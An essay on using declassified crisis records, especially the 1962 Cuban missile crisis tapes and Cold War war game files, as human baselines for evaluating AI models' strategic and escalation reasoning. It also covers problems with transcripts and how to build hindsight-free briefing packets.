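# Declassified records of crisis deliberations as a human baseline for judging AI strategic reasoning

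## Why compare AI models with real leaders in a crisis

Governments are starting to use AI models for national security work, including questions about war and diplomacy that have no agreed right answer. These are large language models, computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write replies to requests. They might summarise documents, predict an adversary's moves and recommend actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement allowing the US military to use its model, Grok, in classified systems, as Axios reported in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

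Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The models therefore need testing, but examiners can't use the usual answer key because none exists for whether a president should bomb, blockade or negotiate. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, give several reasons: states hide what they want, nobody can observe what would have followed from a different choice, and leaders pursue several goals at once. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that tested AI on statecraft, seven of which used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy.

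Jensen and his colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They gave 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 responses, but they had no human answers for comparison, so they could not show whether any model was more forceful than a person would have been. They explain that a fair human sample would have to be large because experts disagree so sharply. They did show that the models differed from one another and that the same model often gave different answers to the same question. When they asked each question five times, all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

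Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with a human baseline, which is data on what people did or said in a situation. The baseline is not meant as a correct answer. Pozniak and Sania want evaluators to use such baselines, but they note that the most relevant data come from real diplomacy, which states are least willing to disclose.

Leaders and their advisers nearly always discuss what to do in a crisis in secret. Declassified records are the main exception, though they usually come out decades later. Once a government declassifies a record, an archive can release the tape, transcript, minutes or notes, sometimes with passages still blacked out. Historians value this material because officials in it often weigh costs and benefits aloud, as War on the Rocks observes in *Amusing Archival Discoveries from the Cold War*. The public usually finds out what a government did, but a record of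 the deliberations also shows which options leaders rejected and why.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, soon known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and secretly taped many of their meetings. According to Brookings in *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, almost all of the advisers, including the military chiefs, recommended air strikes. That best describes the early discussions, because within days many of the civilians had moved towards a naval blockade. Kennedy chose a blockade on 20 October and announced it on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine". It took effect two days later, and Soviet ships carrying arms stopped or turned back.

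On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second message, on 27 October, also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy replied publicly to the first offer only. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove the missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal on 28 October, and the Jupiters were out of Turkey by the following April. Most members of ExComm did not know of this understanding, so even a perfect transcript of their meetings would leave out part of how the crisis ended.

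### Four kinds of human data

Besides archives, researchers use war games, survey experiments and datasets of state actions to study how people behave in crises.

| Kind of data | Who produces it | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived deliberations | Leaders and advisers facing a real decision | Reasons, rejected options and the choice | Repetition, since each crisis happened once |
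| War games with experts | Specialists playing leaders in a hypothetical crisis | Choices, plus reasons if the organisers record the talk | Real stakes |
| Survey experiments | Many respondents, each reading a short scenario | Choices, as the researcher varies one detail | Group discussion and an opponent who reacts |
| Datasets of state actions | Scholars coding what governments did | Actions and outcomes across many disputes | Reasons |

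War games have a practical advantage over archives because the organiser can give people and models the same information and the same options. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, although their players were students, not seasoned officials. Groups of students represented countries or organisations in four simulations, and in each round they picked one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. Six models then received the same briefings and lists. By contrast, a researcher working from the 1962 tapes has to reconstruct what Kennedy knew and what he thought his options were.

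Survey experiments offer even more control. A researcher can change a single detail of a scenario, show each version to a different group of respondents, and attribute any difference in their answers to that detail. Jensen and his colleagues gave their models fixed options partly for this reason. But a survey respondent picks an answer and moves on, with no colleague to object.

Datasets of state actions cover far more cases than records of deliberations do, but they leave out the reasoning behind the actions. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data, one of the best known, grades state actions by level of hostility, from no military action through threats to the use of force. Jensen's team adapted those grades for its own menu of options. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) instead uses UN Security Council draft resolutions, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024, but the speeches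 contain only the reasons governments were willing to give in public. In data of this sort, the blockade of Cuba is a single entry that would be the same whether Kennedy meant to buy time for talks or to prepare an invasion, so a researcher needs the deliberations to tell which he intended.

### Three uses of a baseline

Researchers compare models with people for different purposes, and they do not always say which. The purpose may be description (whether the model behaves like people), calibration (whether it could stand in for people in a simulation) or evaluation (whether it reasons well). Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly useless for another.

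In a descriptive study, Solopova and her colleagues counted how often a model picked the same action as the students. They caution that a match shows similar choices, not necessarily good ones. A match may not show similar thinking either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' decisions were consistent with standard economic theory but came from different mechanisms than people's decisions. In some settings the models behaved much like humans, and in others they diverged sharply.

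War games are expensive, and a model that could play an opposing leader the way a human would is an attractive substitute. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied three models playing opposing leaders in nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne thinks simulations of this kind can be a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning (Payne, 2026).

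There are good reasons to doubt that today's models would pass a comparison with real leaders. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers usually give a model a description of a person, then a situation, then the questions that person would answer. The model's answers often match those of real participants, but the paper reports that models do not react as people do when a small rewording changes the meaning of the situation. That could matter a great deal in a crisis, where "the missiles are ready to fire" and "the missiles will soon be ready to fire" differ by only a few words but call for different decisions. One explanation for such gaps, from *Cross-Centaur* (2026), is that developers train these models to generate text, not to imitate human decision-making.

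Researchers also have no settled way to check whether a model is a good stand-in for people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews the methods. Some researchers test whether human raters can tell a model's answers from a person's. Others compare the answers with what theory predicts, or ask the model to explain itself. In a 2023 experiment that the review discusses, a model's demand for a product generally fell as the price rose, as economists would expect, and the experimenters counted this in the model's favour. Where demand did not fall, they found that promising too, because it might reveal something new about people. If both results count in the model's favour, the test gives little evidence of whether the model responds as people would.

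A human baseline can be misleading when it is used for evaluation. In an example from outside security, Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, had seven models judge 102 investment proposals on which the members of an online organisation had already voted. Models got ten points for each proposal they approved against the members' vote and one point for each they rejected against it, so lower scores were better. OSS-20b agreed with the members most often, on 75 proposals, but got the worst score, 270. GPT-5 agreed with them least often, on 53, and got the best score, 76. The scoring rule rewarded caution, and the members had not been especially cautious. Both the agreement count and the score also take the members' votes as the standard, so neither shows whether the investments were any good.

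The 1962 record poses the same problem. A model that recommended air strikes on the first day would have resembled most of the people in the room. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University said of her team's war games with older models that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", according to The Decoder. General LeMay headed the US Air Force during the missile crisis and pressed President Kennedy to bomb, so a model that behaves like him resembles a real participant, but one whose advice Kennedy rejected.

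Kennedy's own choice can't be treated as the correct answer either. He and his advisers did not know the extent of the nuclear weapons the Soviets already had in Cuba, and a decision can turn out well partly through luck. How closely a model matches what leaders did therefore does not show whether its judgement is good. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) is consistent with this, since the models it tested did well on simple decision tasks without thinking like people. An evaluator needs a separate standard of good reasoning to apply to both leaders and models.

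### What researchers have done with the 1962 record

Payne compared his models' output with the ExComm record only by length. His three models wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning over 21 games and 329 turns, most of them in games that went as far as battlefield nuclear strikes. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his shorter account for King's College London, gives the total as 760,000. He puts ExComm's recorded deliberations at 260,000 words across 43 hours of meetings, about a third of the models' total. The comparison helps a researcher estimate how much text they would have to code, but it is not evidence about reasoning. The models wrote a lot because his instructions required an assessment, a forecast and a decision from each of them on every turn, while ExComm's members were talking to each other and the tapes are incomplete.

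A fuller comparison would code both sets of texts with the same scheme, recording, for instance, which options the speakers raised and why they dropped them. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with archived deliberations. Pozniak and Sania's literature screen, which runs to April 2026, lists five papers that directly test AI on real-world statecraft, and none is about such records.

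Jansen and Pehlke come closest in another part of the same paper, where they had a model play out the missile crisis 60 times as a game of up to four moves, with the two superpowers taking turns. A second model labelled every move as escalating, signalling, de-escalating or waiting, and used the same codebook to label a reference version of the crisis. In 56 of the 60 runs the overall label was de-escalation, as in history. The individual moves matched less well. Among the 43 runs that lasted four moves, the share matching the reference was 54% on the first move, 44% on the second, 35% on the third and 100% on the last. Labels drawn at random would match 25% of the time. One would expect roughly this pattern from a model that had learned how the crisis ended but had learned the middle less well. More importantly, the reference version came from a scholar's game-theoretic account of what the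 two governments did, and the comparison used nothing that was said in ExComm.

Other projects use models to re-enact history without coding any deliberations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes WarAgent, which replays the two world wars with model agents. *Simulating U.S. Presidents for a Friendly Chat* (2026) builds imitations of individual presidents for studying political history.

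*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-enacted the Cuban missile crisis with AI agents playing the United States and the Soviet Union over 13 days. The researchers scored how similar the agents' decisions were to a dated list of what the real governments did. A supervising program inserted a correcting event whenever a run strayed from the storyline, so some of the similarity came from the program rather than the agents. One scoring method gave 72.5 for similarity to history and another gave 53.5. When the researchers made the agent playing Kennedy take a hard line throughout, the simulated crisis ended in limited fighting between the superpowers, yet the scores fell only to 66.3 and 50.9. Because the scores changed so little when the outcome changed from peace to combat, they are a poor guide to whether a model decides as Kennedy did, and an even poorer guide to whether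 it decides well.

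## Choosing the records

None of the re-enactments of the 1962 crisis used what Kennedy's advisers said to one another. A researcher who wants to use those words, or the words of leaders in another crisis, first has to choose among records of very uneven quality. Starting with a decision is easier than starting with an archive. The researcher can pick a meeting at which leaders had to choose, find every surviving record of it, and apply five tests to each.

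1. How close is it to the words people spoke? A tape is closest, then a transcript, then detailed minutes, then a summary someone wrote afterwards.
2. How complete is it? The researcher should list all the conversations that bore on the decision and mark the ones that left no record.
3. Does it cover more than one side? Two governments' records of the same days show how each read the other's signals.
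4. How much do officials still withhold, and which officials?
5. How well known is the case? A model has probably read about a famous crisis in training, including how it ended.

Few records do well on all five criteria. Historians have written most about the crises with the richest records, so a crisis with a long verbatim transcript often has a well-known outcome. How strictly to apply the criteria depends on the study. Short minutes are enough to establish what a president chose, but counting the options people raised requires a tape or something close to it.

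The table applies the tests to eight collections. *Foreign Relations of the United States* is the State Department's published series of documents on American foreign policy. Under Khrushchev, a Kremlin official named Vladimir Malin took notes at meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. US forces captured the tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings after invading Iraq in 2003.

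| Collection | Closeness to speech | Completeness | Sides covered | What is withheld | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy tapes, missile crisis | Recorded speech, hard to hear in places | About 43 hours (260,000 words by Payne's count); key talks untaped | United States | Tapes open; many related military files still closed in 2008 | Extremely |
| Johnson tapes | Recorded speech, mostly telephone calls | 642 to 800 hours; most had no transcript in 2020 | Mainly United States | Mostly open | Some calls famous, most obscure |
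| Nixon tapes | Recorded speech | 3,400 to 3,700 hours, February 1971 to July 1973 | United States, with some foreign visitors | Hundreds of hours unreleased in 2020 | Watergate famous, much of the rest obscure |
| *Foreign Relations of the United States* | Memoranda, minutes, cables and some transcripts | Editors' selection | Mainly United States | Some documents and passages | Varies by crisis |
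| Soviet Presidium notes | Brief notes, often fragments | Patchy | Soviet Union | Much of the surrounding archive | Mostly to specialists |
| Saddam Hussein tapes | Recorded speech, in Arabic | Only what US forces captured | Iraq | Only part is public | Much less than 1962 |
| Diplomatic documents of July 1914 | Cables, letters and a few minutes | Large, but with little discussion | All the main powers | Little now, though early official editions cut or altered documents | Extremely |
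| US political-military games, 1958–72 | Minutes and discussions after play | 26 games in the main study | Invented crises, with American players | Mostly weapons data | Little |

The totals for Johnson and Nixon are ranges because specialists give different figures in the same collection of essays, Evangelista, Goldgeier and colleagues' *Forum 25 on the Importance of White House Presidential Tapes in Scholarship* (2020).

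### What notes leave out

Minutes shorten a discussion drastically. According to Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who contributed to the forum, the transcript of two and a half hours of talk on 16 October 1962 runs to about 87 pages, while the minutes of some later high-level meetings run to six or seven at most. Note-takers drop hesitations, unfinished thoughts and emotion. They are also likely to drop suggestions that nobody took up, which a researcher counting options needs. If a comparison uses minutes for the humans and full output for the model, the model will look more inventive than it is.

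Notes can also change the tone of the remarks they record. Trachtenberg compared the tape of the morning meeting on 27 October with the minutes by Bromley Smith, executive secretary of the National Security Council. Moscow had just proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. On the tape, Kennedy is plainly annoyed that officials have not followed up his earlier interest in the Turkish missiles, and asks, "Have we had any conversations in Turkey, with the Turks?" Smith wrote only that the president recalled asking officials some days before to consider withdrawing the missiles. A coder who had only the minutes would underestimate how much Kennedy wanted a trade.

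Trachtenberg suggests comparing Smith's minutes with the transcripts wherever both exist, to see whether the differences form a pattern. That would be a sensible first step for anyone who plans to fill gaps in the tapes with the minutes.

Written records are especially likely to leave out domestic politics. James Goldgeier and Elizabeth Saunders, two political scientists in the same forum, compared the tape of 18 October with a memorandum by John McCone, director of the CIA. On the tape, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argues that the missiles have not changed the military balance and that the problem is political, including how to deal with the American public. McCone's memorandum omits this.

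People in the same conversation can disagree about what they heard. In January 1961 President Eisenhower briefed Kennedy on Laos, and four participants left accounts. Clark Clifford, a Kennedy adviser, wrote that Eisenhower would intervene alone as a last resort. McNamara wrote that Eisenhower advised against acting alone. Kennedy came away thinking the outgoing administration would support intervention, and Eisenhower's chief of staff recorded both a warning against acting alone and the last-resort exception. A researcher with only one of these accounts would have no reason to suspect that the others differed. A tape would settle what Eisenhower said but, as Goldgeier and Saunders observe, not what his listeners understood, and Kennedy's understanding would shape policy.

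The cables and letters in the July 1914 collections let a researcher follow a message from one capital to another and see how its readers reacted, which the Kennedy tapes cannot do. But the collections contain few records of the conversations in which ministers argued about what to send.

### The dispute over the ExComm transcripts

A tape must be transcribed before anyone can code it or compare it with a model's output, and transcription introduced serious errors into the best-known record. In 1997 the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts of 22 hours of recordings from the missile crisis. Court reporters drafted the text, audio experts reduced the noise, and the two editors listened again and rewrote most of the drafts.

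Sheldon Stern, historian at the Kennedy Library from 1977 to 1999, had worked on the same tapes before their release. In *The Kennedy Tapes* (2000), a magazine review with the same title as the book, he reported that he had checked the whole 18 October transcript against the recording, then parts of the others, and found errors throughout. Some of these errors would reverse the code a researcher gave to a passage.

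| Speaker and date | Published text | What Stern heard | Effect on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kennedy, 18 October | "the invasion of Russian ships" | "the examination of Russian ships" | An inspection becomes an attack |
| General Maxwell Taylor, 18 October | Anti-aircraft sites "have become operational" | They "would soon become operational" | A forecast becomes a fact |
| President Kennedy, 27 October | "compensation" on Cuba | "conversation" on Cuba | Talks become a concession |
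| McNamara, 27 October | "call off these air strikes" | "call up these air squadrons" | Pressure becomes restraint |

The McNamara line still appeared in a second edition, which the University of Virginia's Miller Center published in 2001. Stern argued in History News Network's *Errors Still Afflict the Transcripts of the Kennedy Presidential Recordings* that the printed line made no sense, because the president had scheduled no air strikes for that night and McNamara was asking for more pressure on Moscow. McNamara was proposing to call up 24 reserve squadrons.

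May and Zelikow first replied that Stern had found only seventeen errors in more than 200,000 words, none of them very important. After he published a longer list, they acknowledged that using court reporters had been a mistake and that some of the sound technology had disappointed them. Stern thought the 2001 edition much better, but his book on the meetings listed about 100 key errors in it. Zelikow, May and their colleague Timothy Naftali answered in History News Network's *Presidential Tapes and Transcripts* that almost all his criticisms of that edition came from four conversations on 26 and 27 October. They had gone over those conversations again and accepted some of his corrections but not others. They also pointed out that the Miller Center had put the recordings online, so anyone could check the transcripts against them.

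The editors' defence is reasonable for a general reader or for a researcher counting how often ExComm mentioned Berlin. It is much weaker for a researcher coding decisions, because one wrong word can turn a threat into a concession, and 26 and 27 October are among the days that researcher would most want to use. Stern has made mistakes too. He once attributed a complaint about the blockade to General LeMay, but after listening again he agreed with May and Zelikow that the speaker was General David Shoup.

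The current digital edition, the Miller Center's *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, links to errata for the two volumes that cover the crisis. A researcher should start with these errata, then have two people listen to any passage that a code depends on. An archivist on the Nixon tapes reported that reviewing one hour of recording can take eight hours. At that rate, one person would need about two months to check all 43 hours. The State Department has also become more careful. In a preface to one of its Nixon-era volumes, noted by the Federation of American Scientists, it warns that "the transcript represents solely an interpretation" of the tape.

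The length of the record depends on the edition. The 1997 book had more than 200,000 words from 22 hours, or about 9,000 an hour. Payne's count works out at about 6,000 an hour, so the two totals probably cover different material. Any comparison of text quantities therefore needs a word count from the edition being used.

### What Kennedy did and did not tape

Kennedy controlled the recording system with a hidden switch, and almost no one else in the room knew about it, including Theodore Sorensen, one of his closest aides. The columnist William Safire concluded that such tapes "inherently lie" because the Kennedy brothers posed for history while their colleagues thought aloud and contradicted themselves. Goldgeier and Saunders say only that nobody knows how far presidents were speaking to posterity.

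Safire's charge is hard to reconcile with the tapes. On 16 October Robert Kennedy favoured invading Cuba and wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext, "sink the Maine again or something", a reference to the battleship whose loss helped start the war with Spain in 1898. Such remarks would have undermined the reputation as a "dove from the start" that an admiring biographer later gave him. The president was unguarded too. He had publicly warned Moscow in September against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, and now remarked, "Last month, I should have said that we don't care." He probably meant the tapes for his memoirs and expected to control who heard them. Still, a careful study would report his words separately from those of advisers who did not know about the microphones.

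The gaps in the recordings are a bigger problem than the posing. Luke Nichter, a historian of the tapes, estimates in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues that seven to ten hours of Kennedy's recordings are missing, though not necessarily from the missile crisis. The Miller Center states that Kennedy recorded every ExComm meeting at least in part, but the group was not formally named until 22 October. Two days earlier, Kennedy had settled on the blockade at a meeting with his advisers in the White House residence, where he hardly ever used the recorder. No tape of that meeting exists, so researchers have to rely on minutes for the most important American choice of the crisis.

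The offer on Turkey is even harder to reconstruct. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy and a few advisers agreed in the Oval Office on what his brother Robert would tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nobody taped that discussion or the meeting with Dobrynin that followed, so historians have pieced both together from memoirs and written reports of the meeting. *U.S. Displays Secret Records From Cuban Missile Crisis*, in The Moscow Times, reports that drafts of Robert Kennedy's memorandum about the meeting were among more than 2,700 pages due for release in 2012. The National Archives kept some of his files closed because they contained classified material.

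A researcher can fairly compare ExComm's hours of taped argument about a trade with a model's reasoning about one, but should not treat the tapes as a record of the discussion that produced the offer.

### Is 1962 a poor example?

In the mid-1980s the military historian Eliot Cohen published an essay urging people to stop studying the Cuban missile crisis. He thought it was unlike other post-war crises and of little use as a guide for statesmen. He also thought it had done harm by convincing Kennedy's advisers that they could manage a crisis through carefully measured signals, which they then tried to do by bombing North Vietnam.

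The journalist Michael Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2008), accepts much of this. He argues that the crisis is a poor model of crisis management because the leaders controlled so little of it. Dobbs found that Khrushchev had turned the Soviet missile ships around more than a day before the supposed confrontation of 24 October, when, in the popular story, they came "eyeball to eyeball" with American warships and the Soviets blinked. On 27 October an American U-2 on a routine mission strayed over the Soviet Far East, and Soviet fighters went up to shoot it down. Neither Kennedy nor his advisers had known that such flights were continuing. Dobbs describes ExComm's meeting that Saturday afternoon as exhausted men stumbling towards a compromise, which Kennedy's aides later claimed was a clever diplomatic manoeuvre.

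This is a strong objection to teaching the 1962 crisis as a model of good management, but not to using it as a baseline. If tired officials misread reports and misunderstood each other, a researcher wants the baseline to include that behaviour. Dobbs himself defends studying the crisis, arguing that it is the best-documented case of a president making decisions under extreme danger.

Cohen's other complaint, that the crisis was unrepresentative, applies however well the crisis was documented, and Dobbs strengthens it. He believes the outcome could have been very different under another president, and he cites Robert Kennedy's view that if any of half a dozen of the ExComm advisers had been president, the result would very likely have been a catastrophic war. If they are right, a baseline from 1962 largely reflects President Kennedy himself. Researchers who used only this crisis could measure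 how a model differs from him and his circle, but they would need other crises, with other leaders, to draw conclusions about how leaders in general behave.

### Which crises leave records

Other crises with comparable records are hard to find. Six American presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, recorded conversations, but the early collections are small. Roosevelt's has about eight hours, mostly of press conferences, and Truman's has about ten. Nixon's tapes helped force him from office, and as far as historians know, no president since has taped comprehensively. Large collections of verbatim American deliberations therefore cover only 1962 to 1973. For later crises, researchers will mostly have notes and memoranda.

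Crisis records are released slowly and unevenly. The Kennedy Library began opening its missile crisis tapes in the early 1980s but did not release the last 45 hours of the president's recordings until January 2012 (UPI, 2012). Dobbs estimated in 2008 that less than half of the US records on the crisis were public. Most files from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Strategic Air Command and the Air Force were still closed. Dobbs spent three years asking the Air Force for information about the stray U-2 and received nothing.

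This leaves White House civilians far better represented than Pentagon officers. In 1962 the military chiefs were also among the most forceful advisers. A model compared only with the tapes could therefore look more aggressive than the people recorded on them, even if it was well within the range of opinion across the government.

The records a government releases also affect how historians judge its leaders. Early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis came from Kennedy's circle and described it as a triumph. According to Morgan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023), as tapes and Soviet sources appeared, historians came to describe it as a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to luck.

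US material dominates because American presidents made the tapes, archives and courts there opened many of them, and universities paid for the transcripts. Moscow has released much less. Dobbs found official Soviet and Cuban records largely closed to Western historians. The historian Serhii Plokhy partly got around this by using archives in Ukraine, where many of the Soviet units sent to Cuba had been based. Elsewhere, records often became public only after a defeat. Germany's new republican government published the Kaiser's papers on July 1914 after the monarchy fell, and the public can hear Saddam Hussein's meetings because an invading army seized the tapes.

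The available human baseline therefore consists largely of Americans in the Cold War, plus a few governments that lost power. None of their crises ended in nuclear war, which is a separate statistical problem. Adding the Iraqi tapes or the Presidium notes would make the baseline less American, but both need translating, and translators, like court reporters, can lose a threat or a hedge.

### Officials in invented crises

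War games avoid some of these limits. During the Cold War, senior American officials regularly played out hypothetical crises, and the records of many games are now public. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses records of 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972 to examine why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. These records include discussions held after the games, in which players explained their choices.

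Pauly looked for five kinds of reason for holding back. Players talked about fear of retaliation in twelve games, the weapons' lack of military usefulness in nine, and damage to reputation in eight. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, ethical reasons came up in three games and concern about precedent in one. Fear of retaliation was the sole reason in five games. These counts fit poorly with the theory that a moral taboo restrains leaders, though players may hold moral objections that they don't voice in front of colleagues.

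War game records have several advantages as a baseline. Some players also advised presidents in real crises. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, joined General LeMay in the SIGMA games on Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution, those games predicted that the American bombing strategy would fail and that the war would be long and costly. During the missile crisis, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, remarked that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to exercises designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling. Officials who declassify the files tend to remove data on weapons and leave the deliberations, because decisions about an imaginary war don't need to be kept secret. Few of the games are famous, so their outcomes are less likely to be in a model's training data.

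Pauly also found that senior officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Solopova and her colleagues compared models with students, but a model that matches students could still be more willing to escalate than officials would be. Professional background may also matter. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that in games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to use nuclear weapons while social scientists held back.

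The drawback, as with any war game, is that the players' choices had no real consequences. The records can show how experienced people argue about nuclear weapons, but there is no real outcome by which to judge their restraint, and the same people might have acted differently with lives at stake.

Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON, a 1972 game, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited fight and doubted that anyone could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as fear of retaliation, but Ludvik thinks it could equally count as a judgement that the weapons were not useful.

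He also objects that Pauly's appendix describes most scenarios in only a few words. One game, POLEX I, is described only as a "Poland crisis". The players' decision not to use nuclear weapons would be unsurprising if the scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood aside, but much more striking if it put Soviet and NATO troops in direct combat. A researcher who wanted to give POLEX I to a model would have to consult the original game file to find out what information the players had.

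## Rebuilding what leaders knew, without hindsight

The difficulty with POLEX I also arises in real crises. A researcher who wants to compare a model with Kennedy has to give the model only the information Kennedy had, but historians now know far more, including what the Soviets had in Cuba and that nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

To avoid hindsight, researchers can build a briefing packet containing only the information that had reached the leaders by a decision point. A decision point is a dated moment when leaders had to choose and the record shows what they chose. The method combines ordinary archival practice with precautions from psychology. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a set of such packets for testing AI.

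### From archive to packet

The researcher first searches the tapes and minutes for every decision an adviser asked for, including those the president put off. On the morning of 27 October, for example, McNamara wanted the Navy to be ready to board a Soviet ship, the Graznyy, then about 600 miles out. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he proposed stopping the ship by force if its crew refused, and sinking it if it carried prohibited cargo. No clash followed, so a historian who picks only the moments that turned out to matter could easily leave this one out.

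The next step is to list the documents that had reached the leaders by the chosen moment. The list goes by date of receipt, which can be well after the events a document describes. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum prepared for the NSC Executive Committee, October 27* described five of the six known medium-range missile sites in Cuba as apparently fully operational. The U.S. State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962), a report by two intelligence committees and the National Photographic Interpretation Center, judged that all 24 launchers were operational. Its main evidence was photographs taken on 26 October, but the report is dated 28 October. Filing it under the date of the photographs would give a model information that Kennedy did not have on the 27th.

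The document must also have reached the decision-makers. The U.S. State Department's *October 27, 1962* (1962), a list of the day's papers, includes a briefing for the Joint Chiefs on Soviet military personnel in Cuba. Unless another record shows that someone passed the briefing on to ExComm, it does not belong in a packet about Kennedy's choices. Distribution lists, stamps and minutes can show who received a paper. The minutes for that morning, for instance, record McCone going through the first two pages of a CIA crisis memorandum.

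The researcher then removes anything learned later and separates information from advice. General Taylor told the afternoon meeting that the Joint Chiefs wanted a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later. A researcher counting the options a model generates on its own has to leave this recommendation out of the packet, even though everyone at the table heard it, but should include it when testing what the model chooses after receiving the advice.

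Finally, a second historian makes a separate list from the same files, and the two compare lists. If they can't tell whether a document arrived in time, they can mark it as doubtful, and the researcher can run the test with and without it.

### The afternoon of 27 October 1962

ExComm met at 4 p.m. that day. The group had to decide how to answer Khrushchev and, later, whether to attack the anti-aircraft site that had shot down the U-2. Its information changed between those decisions, so the meeting needs at least two packets.

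According to *Black Saturday, October 27, 1962* (2012), on the history blog JFK+50, the Soviets fired two missiles at the plane at 11.19 a.m. Washington time. But in the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), McNamara opened the afternoon meeting by reporting that one plane was overdue and several had met ground fire. Near the end, Taylor read out a late report that the wreckage was on the ground and the pilot was dead. By then, if the minutes follow the order of the discussion, Kennedy had ordered the next day's flights to go without fighter escort and had put off deciding how to return fire.

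| Item | When it happened | When ExComm learned of it | Packet on the reply to Khrushchev | Packet on the anti-aircraft site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's private offer | 26 October | That night | Include | Include |
| His public demand about Turkey | 27 October | During the 10 a.m. meeting | Include | Include |
| Five missile sites apparently operational | By the latest low-level flight | CIA memorandum of 27 October | Include | Include |
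| Launchers for Luna battlefield rockets | Photographed 25 October | Briefing on 26 October | Include | Include |
| U-2 lost over Cuba | Late morning, 27 October | In stages during the 4 p.m. meeting | "One plane is overdue" | Wreckage found, pilot dead |
| Another U-2 over Soviet territory | 27 October | During the 4 p.m. meeting | Leave out | Include |
| Nuclear warheads in Cuba | Arrived 4 October | Not during the crisis | Leave out | Leave out |
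| True number of Soviet troops | Built up before the crisis | Not during the crisis | Leave out | Leave out |
| Nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines | Left port 1 October | Not during the crisis | Leave out | Leave out |
| Near-use of a torpedo on submarine B-59 | Night of 27 October | Not during the crisis | Leave out | Leave out |

The first packet stops at McNamara's opening report and the second at Taylor's. A few entries need checking against the tape. JFK+50 reports that McNamara, not Taylor, told the president about the U-2. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the meeting about the plane over Soviet territory, but Kennedy may have heard about it earlier.

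The exact time of Taylor's news is also uncertain. The U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* show that the Joint Chiefs learned at 6 p.m. of an intercepted message saying the Cubans had recovered the pilot's body. At 6.30 Taylor was back to brief them on the White House meeting, so ExComm must have had his report before then. The cause of the loss was uncertain too. According to the report of 28 October, a missile was the likely cause, but the pilot might have run short of oxygen. The packet should therefore quote what Taylor read out and leave out what investigators established afterwards.

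#### The two letters

By the afternoon of October 27, ExComm had both of Khrushchev's messages but did not know why they differed. In the published transcripts (*October 27, 1962*, Bundy and Blight 1987), McGeorge Bundy suggests that hard-liners in the Kremlin had overruled the private offer. Llewellyn Thompson, the group's Soviet specialist, wonders whether Moscow had taken a remark by Austria's foreign minister as an American hint about a trade. Blight, who annotated the transcripts, wrote that the connection between the letters was still a mystery 25 years later. A packet should include both texts without explaining why they differ.

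A packet for the morning would need to be even more confusing, because two complete, numbered letters would give a model a clearer picture than anyone at the table had. Kennedy first learned of the public demand from a news report, which said that Khrushchev had told him "yesterday" he would trade the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Someone objected, "He didn't really say that, did he?" Rusk asked for a check on whether the letter on the news wire was the one they had seen the night before. Even after more of the text arrived, the group could not tell whether the demand covered only Turkey or all of NATO's bases.

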